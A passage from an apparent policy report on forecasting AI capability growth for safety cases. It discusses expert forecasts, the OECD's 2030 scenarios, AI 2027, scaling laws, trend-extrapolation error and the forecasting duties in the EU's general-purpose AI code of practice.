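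The method of combining forecasts therefore matters. A developer that takes the median of the experts' 95th percentiles gets roughly the 65 hours and discards their disagreement, while one that mixes their whole distributions gets roughly the 100 hours. Mixing is better for an upper bound, because the developer doesn't know which expert is right. Companies that pool their forecasts, as the EU's code of practice allows, face the same choice.

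AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting at least two points on the distribution and, where there is room, the range of disagreement. On one question about automation by 2103, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 25% to 100%, a disagreement that a single median year would not show.

Panels may misjudge their own uncertainty. If a panel's 90th percentiles are well calibrated, about one outcome in ten should exceed them, and an analyst can check this once enough questions have resolved. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. Until more forecasts resolve, a developer can at least look at the panel members who expect the fastest progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, and GPT-5.2 did not surpass that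 forecast within weeks.

### Four storylines to 2030

The best-known institutional scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists and wrote four scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, adopted all four.

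In *Progress Stalls*, AI in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs detailed prompting and review. In *Progress Slows*, AI is a useful assistant on well-defined tasks of hours or days. In *Progress Continues*, AI does many professional tasks of up to a month in digital settings with little supervision, but it still can't learn continually as people do. In *Progress Accelerates*, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own broad goals, but most robots still lag behind human workers.

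Hobbs and colleagues also tied each storyline to METR's task horizon, using an explicit rule for how the horizon's doubling time changes. The last column below shows the result of applying each rule to GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025.

| Scenario | Rule for the task horizon | 80% horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 52 minutes |
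| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 14 hours |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | About 245 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 2,000 years of human work |

The figure in the bottom row is so large because the curve goes to infinity in the middle of 2031. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues describe their projections as illustrative and the 10% as "relatively arbitrary", so the 2,000 years is not a forecast.

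Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios because they considered the uncertainty too great. They add that the set doesn't cover every plausible future. Progress could, for example, be fast until 2027 and then stop. The specialists they consulted mostly expected something between *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*, but all of them considered a wide range plausible, and for some that range included a variant in which AI exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

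The middle of the range that the specialists expected lies below *Progress Continues*, so the scenario's name doesn't justify treating it as the official central scenario. Having four scenarios also doesn't justify giving each a 25% chance.

The scenarios are hard for a developer to use for a one-year bound because they differ widely by 2030 but hardly at all in the first year. Twelve months after GPT-5, the rules give 80% horizons of 78 minutes for *Slows*, 85 for *Continues* and 90 for *Accelerates*, but METR measured 186 minutes for Mythos Preview after only nine months.

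METR had changed its task set in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. Even if GPT-5's 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the accelerating path would give only about 140 minutes after a year. The most extreme scenario in the set was therefore too slow over the period that most safety cases need to cover. This isn't a fault in a paper meant to help governments think about 2030, but a developer can't assume from the name "Progress Accelerates" that the numbers are conservative enough for next spring.

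Britain's Government Office for Science has published a similar set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, with five scenarios grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. An earlier British report, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, explains that such scenarios are meant to help find a course of action that can withstand a range of futures, and that they are not predictions.

### AI 2027 and the most likely date

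*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a much more detailed storyline. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research, and it has two alternative endings. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have been forecasting AI for years. The authors say in a footnote that the scenario is close to their mode, the outcome they consider most likely, and that their median dates for AGI are somewhat later.

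A forecast's mode can come well before its median when the possible dates have a long tail. If someone thinks AGI will probably arrive within a few years but might take several decades, the late dates make the median later, while the most likely year stays early. For a lognormal distribution with median m, the mode is m × e^(−σ²). With a hypothetical median of five years and a σ of 0.8, the mode is about 2.6 years away, and the chance that AGI arrives by then is only 21%.

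The scenario is therefore faster than its authors' central forecast, but it isn't an upper bound on speed. In the invented example, a developer who prepared for the modal date would be too late about one time in five, or nearly one time in three with a σ of 0.5. Without the authors' full distribution, a reader can't tell how cautious it would be to plan for the scenario.

The scenario's details make it even less probable. If a story contains ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Readers who treat *AI 2027* as its authors' prediction make the same kind of mistake as those who called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

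So far, events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of that year was about 81%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that events were running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This is evidence against using *AI 2027* as a central scenario, but not against using it as an upper bound, since an upper bound should usually turn out to be too fast.

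### Planning for many futures

Some planners think it is a mistake to look for the most likely scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should ask what they would need to be able to do in many different crises. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as cutting off a rogue model's access to computers, rather than an ability of an AI system.

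Mengesha and colleagues object to planning on the modal forecast mainly because even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country faced COVID-19, which spread through people without symptoms. The influenza plans hadn't allowed for that. The researchers want plans to cover the full range of possible futures and to show that range openly.

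Their method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers, giving up to eight scenarios per class. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors hold the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they kept the most severe.

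They then listed 65 actions a government might need to take. For each action in each scenario, a rater decides whether it applies, whether a competent government could do it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the finished table, such as counting the scenarios in which an action helps without causing serious harm, or considering only the worst scenarios.

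In a small pilot, the team itself rated 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The number of the 13 actions that a scenario made indispensable varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. The team cautions against relying on the numbers.

If that finding holds in a larger study, developers might need several safety-case scenarios for each type of harm, varying who has access and how much the AI does on its own. They usually organise their arguments by type of harm, so a developer might write one upper-bound scenario for hacking and another for biology. But a hacking model that one state agency controls might need very different safeguards from one that anyone can run without supervision, perhaps as different as those for hacking and biology.

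### Choosing without probabilities

The theory behind this approach is decision-making under deep uncertainty, which applies when experts can't agree how likely the possible futures are. A planner looks for an option that does acceptably in all of them. Sarma and colleagues compare the approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

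One common rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same future. In an example with invented numbers, a company choosing a design horizon estimates the total cost of reassessments and accidents, in millions of pounds, on three capability paths.

| Design horizon | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Greatest regret |
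|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| 24 months | 1 | 10 | 60 | 55 |

The six-month horizon is preferable because it avoids a large loss when progress is fast and is only slightly worse when progress is slow or steady. This comparison did not require estimating any probabilities.

But the result depends on which paths are included as columns. If the company drops the fast path as too far-fetched, the greatest regrets become 3, 1 and 8, and the 12-month horizon becomes the best choice. If someone adds a path on which AI becomes dangerous within weeks, even a six-month horizon may look reckless, and the best option may be not to release the model. Deciding which paths are too unlikely to include is a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

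Mengesha and colleagues concede that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in their library acts as a hidden weighting. They cite an American set of 15 national planning scenarios, of which 12 involved terrorism, so the resulting list of needs leaned heavily towards terrorism. Their own library fits a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. Sampling every combination of declared questions makes such choices visible, but the result still depends on which questions were chosen.

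Probability can't be avoided altogether, but the company needs less of it than a full forecast would require. In the table, a six-month horizon costs 2 million more than a 12-month one if progress is slow or steady, and 25 million less if it is fast. Its expected cost is lower whenever the chance p of fast progress satisfies

25p > 2(1 − p),

which means p above about 7%. Experts who disagree over whether the chance is 15% or 50% can still agree on six months. A company that leaves the fast path out is claiming that its chance is below 7%, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of that.

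According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. This rule works only if someone can estimate the chance, and for new AI risks the estimates are very poor. A developer with no better estimate could keep a scenario in the set unless it has a specific reason to think the scenario can't happen within the design horizon, such as a chip shortage that would last longer than the horizon.

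The developer can also attach a review trigger to every scenario it excludes. Mengesha and colleagues' method does not include triggers, but Sarma and colleagues suggest some that would overturn plans based on slow progress. One is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either might come too late for a developer with a one-year horizon, which would do better to set its triggers earlier on the same path, for example at a project of several days.

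## Whether AI progress follows a stable law

A developer who extends a trend for another year, or drops a fast scenario as too unlikely, needs a reason to think capability grows in a regular way. The best reason would be a known mechanism, like the physics that links ocean warming to sea level rise. Without one, evidence that similar trends in other technologies have usually continued would still help. A developer could also point to limited supplies of chips and electricity, since AI can't grow for long without more of both. Each argument has some evidence behind it, but they don't all apply equally far into the future.

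### Scaling laws

The nearest thing to a mechanism is the neural scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of model size, training data and compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models in 2022 and fitted this formula:

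L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less data.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss to 1.86. That raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.5%.

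The constants came from curve fitting, and Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues got different values when they tried to reproduce them in 2024. Theorists have tried to explain why the curve has this shape.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued in 2020 that the exponent comes from the geometry of the data. Images or sentences vary in a limited number of independent ways, d. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into roughly N regions and fit a simple function in each, so the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the functions are straight-line approximations, their error grows with the square of the width, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−4/d). If d is 50, doubling the size of the model reduces the loss above the floor by only about 5%.

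Yasaman Bahri and colleagues found in 2021 that the exponent depends on what limits the model's performance, so it can change when the limiting factor changes. If a model of fixed size has plenty of data, the remaining error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, whatever the data are like. If the model is large and data are scarce, the exponent depends on the geometry of the data, much as Sharma and Kaplan proposed.

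In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different picture, the quantization model. It assumes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, and that the network learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If how often the k-th piece is useful is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors on the rest, and those errors add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). The total error therefore follows a smooth power law even though the model gains each piece suddenly.

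All three theories lead to power laws, so a smooth loss curve can't show which is right, but they have different implications for a safety case. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, a model improves gradually across the whole range of its data, whereas in Michaud's, it can lack a particular skill entirely and then have it after slightly more training. All three theories relate loss to inputs rather than to time, so the pace of progress depends on how quickly companies increase those inputs.

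### From prediction error to dangerous capability

Safety cases assess what someone can do with a model, and loss is a poor guide to that. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to carry out a certain attack. If learning the attack cuts a model's loss on those tokens by 3, its average loss falls by 0.00003, too little to notice. A developer could predict its next model's loss almost perfectly and still not know whether the model will have learned the attack.

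Loss also leaves out much of what has improved recent models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still treat Hoffmann's formula as the basic model of training, but they point out that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Better scaffolds and larger token budgets can raise a model's performance without further training, which leaves its loss unchanged. Touzet and colleagues observe that AI developers, unlike reactor designers, have no blueprint from which to work out what their system will do.

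Some researchers relate compute directly to benchmark scores instead of to loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope from Epoch's data of about 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. The relationship looks nearly linear in log compute across many orders of magnitude.

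It doesn't fix the rate of progress, though. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They also use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute to reach the same capability. Together these imply 6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or about 17 points a year. The best score on the index actually rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, as Epoch AI found. The calculation roughly fits the recent period but is twice too fast for the earlier one, when compute was growing at a similar pace. (It may count some algorithmic progress twice, because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods.)

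### Regularities without a mechanism

Engineers have long made forecasts from trends they couldn't explain. Moore's law, in its general form, is the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, is the claim that cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other proposed laws on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which meant taking the data up to a past date, forecasting the costs that followed, and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well.

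The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. If output grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as output to the power −w, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that when one law over-predicts, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. The laws would give different predictions if production stopped growing exponentially. AI forecasters face the same ambiguity, because capability that appears to rise with time may actually be rising with compute. In that case, the trend over time will last only as long as companies keep increasing their chip purchases at the same exponential rate.

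Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per step and n(t) is a random shock with variance K². Shocks accumulate, so a lucky year moves the whole future path. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m changes and then projects that average τ steps ahead. The forecast error has two parts:

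- The future shocks add up. There are τ of them, so their total variance is τK².
- The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong. As an average of m noisy changes, it has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies it by τ, so its contribution to the variance is τ²K²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances they contribute to the forecast error add up to K²(τ + τ²/m). Future shocks contribute more when the forecast horizon τ is shorter than the data record m. The two contributions are equal at τ = m, and the error in the drift contributes more at longer horizons.

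To apply this to AI, suppose a developer has two years of quarterly data on task horizons, so m is 8. The average doubling time is four months, or 0.75 doublings a quarter, and K is half a doubling per quarter. (Both figures are invented.) For a forecast one year ahead, τ is 4 and the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/8) = 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22 doublings. That puts the 95th percentile two doublings above the central forecast.

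| Forecast range | Central growth | 95th percentile, independent shocks | 95th percentile, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 7-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 32-fold | 48-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | About 630-fold | About 1,300-fold |

The last column is there because Farmer and Lafond's own data rejected the simple formula. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. Their corrected variance is K²A\* / (1 + θ²), where

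A\* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

and θ measures the persistence. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all ranges up to 20 years. The table also assumes that the developer knows K. If it has to estimate K from the same eight quarters, the one-year figure rises from 48-fold to about 63-fold.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on more than 6,000 forecasts, which strengthens this evidence. The technologies' histories include trend breaks, so the forecast errors already reflect how often trends changed and by how much. METR's percentile for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, covered uncertainty about the numbers but not a change in the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, progress was also slightly slower than predicted, which is the safer direction of error for an upper bound.

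AI may not belong with these technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, so their results apply to technologies already known to be improving. AI capability also has no natural unit, unlike the costs they forecast. The fastest-improving technology in their set was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. A task horizon that doubles every four months grows by 2.08 a year on the same scale, about two and a half times as fast. Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable, and extending that relationship to AI would make K more than twice the value used in the table. The relationship can't be relied on so far outside its data, but it is a reason to think the table's figures are too narrow rather than too wide.

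### Chips, power, data and money

A firm limit on inputs would help a reviewer most, because it could limit how fast AI progresses, as the speed of ice limits how fast the sea rises. Cunningham and colleagues describe several candidates. Power supplies or local opposition could hold back data centres, and objectors stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. High-quality data could run short, though researchers disagree about whether algorithmic progress reduces the need for data or comes mostly from better data. Money could also run out, since spending that tripled every year would grow 81-fold in four years, from $100 billion to about $8 trillion.

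These limits are real, but most are too distant to matter within a one-year design horizon. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, so training runs can't keep growing at the present rate indefinitely. But if the largest run used 5% of the stock today (an invented figure) and its compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would take nearly ten years to need the whole stock.

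A company that could buy no more chips could still make one training run several times larger by moving compute from experiments to training, though this would harm its later research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments.

Algorithms can also keep improving under a ceiling on compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. On the slope above, a threefold gain adds 7 index points a year and a tenfold gain adds 15, which would match the entire recent pace with no growth in compute. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been much larger at large scale, so many improvements may help only developers who keep adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate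 an extreme case with C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A already exceeds T, better algorithms add no capability until T rises above A.

A chip shortage would set a useful upper bound if that extreme case were close to the truth, but the evidence doesn't show that it is. A developer who argues from a chip shortage therefore has to bound both the chips a company can obtain before the next review and what its researchers might do with them.

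### The change in 2024

AI progress has had one clear trend break. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR's task horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

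The size of the break depends heavily on a few old models. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, scores 109 on the index, and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scores 127, a rise of nearly 8 points a year. Starting three months later with GPT-3.5, which scores 119, would lower that rate to about 4 points a year and make the acceleration much larger. GPT-3.5's score has an interval from 104 to 122, and Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

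The scale is also open to question. *General capability*, an online post, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point and a 15-point gap may not mean the same thing at different levels. Stretching one end of such a scale could turn a gradual curve into a straight line, but no smooth stretching could remove a sharp bend, because it would change the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. However, each year has so few leading models that a sharp bend is hard to tell from a gradual curve.

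Epoch AI tried to determine the shape of AI progress by fitting eight curves to each of four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data and ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. On the three measures that showed acceleration, a pair of straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep as other models'. On individual measures, several accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test also can't show which curve to trust over three years, when the curves are far apart.

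Progress has been steady since the break. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. This is good evidence that the faster pace wasn't a brief spurt.

At the time, it wasn't clear whether the trend had steepened. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that the data fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth closer to the old average. It forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's task horizon of three and a half hours on the enlarged task set, that rate gives about seven and a half hours six months later. Claude Opus 4.6 then measured 12 hours, though the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include the forecast. A single jump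 and a steeper slope look much the same soon after a trend changes, and waiting to tell them apart could use up most of a design horizon.

The next change may be a slowdown. The philosopher Toby Ord, discussing his essays on AI and compute in 2026, said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning yields little capability per unit of compute. Like the similar prediction about task horizons, his forecast is a reason to make the central scenario slower after 2026, but not to lower the upper bound.

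### When AI does the research

Unlike ordinary technologies such as solar panels, AI may help build its own successors as it becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any growth in the number of human researchers or chips.

In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

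1. How much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this at 1.
2. How much research effort rises with each additional point on Epoch's index.
3. How many index points a gain in efficiency brings, which is the slope of 6.5.

The condition therefore holds if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering work in general were not conclusively above zero. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, so the product is about 0.56.

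Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from a staff survey and a speed-up on individual tasks raises total research effort by less. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. However, each point seems to add more than it used to. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. A roughly tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points would have been enough to cross the threshold, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. But they were using a stronger internal model, so the gain was presumably spread over more than 16 points.

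A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still break a trend. In the model's simplest form, a product of 0.56 multiplies the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, for the same growth in researchers and chips. That is close to the 1.9-fold acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic, although the match may be a coincidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because its sample was small and its questions were coarse.

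The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations like this, mostly in work that computers can check. Such an acceleration is still dangerous for a developer if it improves AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities, even if progress stalls a year later.

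### What climate scientists can rely on

Climate projections also reach beyond anything on record, but they start from conservation of energy. The Earth warms until it radiates as much heat as it absorbs, and physicists can calculate how much extra heat a given amount of carbon dioxide traps. Conservation of energy will hold in 2100 as it does today, but the projections are still uncertain because clouds and other feedbacks are hard to model. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and more than 40 years later the IPCC's likely range was still 2.5 to 4°C.

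Physics also doesn't determine how much coal people will burn, so climate scientists make their projections conditional on emissions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues used this separation to test 17 projections published since 1970. Ten matched the warming that followed. When the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 did, so the physics had been more accurate than the guesses about what people would do.

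AI forecasters could run the same kind of test. They might predict how much the index will rise if training compute grows fourfold, so that later analysts could distinguish a wrong guess about investment from a wrong theory of capability. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to compare the predictions of influential AI models with outcomes, with scrutiny like that in climate modelling. AI forecasts would probably do worse than climate models, because the link from compute to capability is only a fitted curve, and reasoning models changed the pace of progress within a year.

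Human choices also affect AI sooner than they affect the climate. The climate responds slowly, so scenarios with very different emissions give similar temperatures for the first couple of decades. A company can double the compute for a training run, or pause the run, within weeks.

### Projecting months rather than years

The case for projecting trends over short ranges is that progress has inertia. A company's next few models may already exist, as Anthropic's unreleased ones did in autumn 2026, and they run on chips already in place. A change in the growth rate also takes time to matter. If progress became 90% faster tomorrow, capability after six months would be only about five and a half months ahead of the old trend, so a safety margin worth another six months of ordinary progress would cover a repeat of the 2024 change in slope. Under the random-walk formula, uncertainty also grows with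 the length of the projection. In the worked example with correlated shocks, the 95th percentile is about three times the central forecast after six months and 20 times after two years. The alternative to a trend is usually expert opinion, and the LEAP experts' forecasts of task horizons and programming scores proved too low within weeks or months.

The case against a stable law is that the record is short and the worst errors come suddenly. The index covers about five years and contains one clear break. If breaks happen at random, that record is consistent with anything from under a 1% chance to about a two-in-three chance of another break in the next year. The trend also describes benchmark results, mostly in subjects where companies can train against automatic checks. A specific dangerous skill might appear without visibly changing the trend. If AI-assisted research speeds up, it will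 do so first inside companies, where outsiders can't measure it.

The argument from inertia is stronger for a design horizon of months, as long as the upper-bound scenario allows for both a sudden jump and faster growth. It fails over two or three years, because the forecast then depends on investment, algorithms and feedback that nobody can yet predict.

Even a forecast covering only a few months needs a separate allowance for a jump in scores. In May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score on Epoch's index, 132. At the old rate of 8 points a year, a forecaster would have expected the best score to rise by about 4.5 points by mid-December. A cautious forecaster might have doubled that to 9. OpenAI's o1 then scored 142, a rise of 10.

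## What company policies and European rules require

The European Union already expects AI companies to forecast over periods of six and twelve months. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

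Companies that sign the code write two kinds of document. A framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models. A model report argues that the risks from a particular model are acceptable, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

### A date for the next risk tier

For each serious risk, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, the company must normally define risk tiers, which are measurable levels that work like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and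 uncertainties.

This measure requires a company to estimate when its models will reach the capability set for the next tier. The company can use the same growth curve that METR used in November 2025 to project capability at a fixed date. The estimate covers every model the company has, including those that only its own staff use. But the date depends mostly on future models, so it doesn't help much in estimating how much outsiders could gain from a model already on sale.

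British nuclear regulators use almost the same words when they require operators to plan for "reasonably foreseeable" climate change, but they also want a credible maximum scenario, which has no counterpart in the European code. A company that gives a range of 12 to 30 months satisfies the measure whether it thinks the chance of crossing the tier within 12 months is 5% or 25%. A reviewer who wants to use the estimate as an upper bound would have to ask the company for that probability.

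A company must name a date for the next tier, but the other forecasting provisions don't require it to reach that date by extrapolation. Measure 3.1 obliges companies to gather information that doesn't come from the model itself. It lists "forecasting of general trends" in compute, data, energy and algorithmic efficiency only as an example method, alongside web searches and expert interviews, so a company can skip the forecasting. A recital (an introductory clause that guides how the rest is read) adds that companies should take research trends into account when they identify risks. After release, a company must also make its best efforts to collect evidence that bears on its estimate.

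### Margins and conditions for lapse

The company has to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues don't specify the margin's size, but they require it to reflect capability gains after the assessment, the chance that tests missed some of the model's ability, and the chance that people will get round the safeguards. One of their examples of uncertainty is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If taken seriously, this would require a company whose last forecast was a year too late to leave a larger margin in its next one.

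The model report must describe the margin and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It must also do so if further training, new tools or a larger computing budget materially change what the model can do, or if researchers find much better ways of testing it. The testing requirement is useful for inability arguments because a better test can undermine an old result even if the model hasn't changed.

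The deadline depends on who causes the change. If the company alters the model and puts the new version on the market, it must finish the new assessment first. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, the company only has to update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. A company must also act before proceeding if it can foresee that the risks will "soon" be unacceptable, but the code doesn't define "soon". A cautious company could take it to mean any time before its next review, while a hasty one could take it to mean within a few weeks.

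### Six months and twelve

The code requires each regular review to cover the company's plans for the period until the next one is due. A company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. Each report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ in capability. The company must also review its framework at least once a year, and consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next twelve months.

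A forecast that ends on the day the next report is due leaves no time to act on bad news. The company can also submit the report up to 15 business days late if it gives the AI Office an interim version and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. Britain's flood planners set their trigger points early enough to build the next defence before it is needed. An equivalent forecast would cover six months plus the time the company takes to strengthen its safeguards.

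The six-month rule has three exemptions. A company doesn't need to send a new report if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The third exemption applies when the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed since the last report. Affordances are, broadly, what a model's surroundings let it do, such as the tools it can reach. A company could argue that a model with fixed weights hasn't changed, even if outsiders have spent six months improving the software around it. But the wording gives a regulator grounds to disagree, because Samwald and colleagues list extra tools and extra computation at the time of use among the changes that can require an update.

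The recitals and measures give no reason for choosing six months or twelve. The general rationale is that companies should keep their risk management current as models improve, which would support three months equally well. Whether six months is short enough depends on the rate of progress and the size of the margin.

In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of monitoring frontier AI development and working out its consequences. They wanted a foresight unit, regular reviews of the code, such as every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. Without such a unit, the regulator has little means of checking the estimates that companies send it.

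### Pooled forecasts

Comparing companies with each other is one possible check. The code already lets a company use forecasts made jointly with other providers. On 27 March 2026, the Commission and the signatories discussed pooling anonymised forecasts twice a year.

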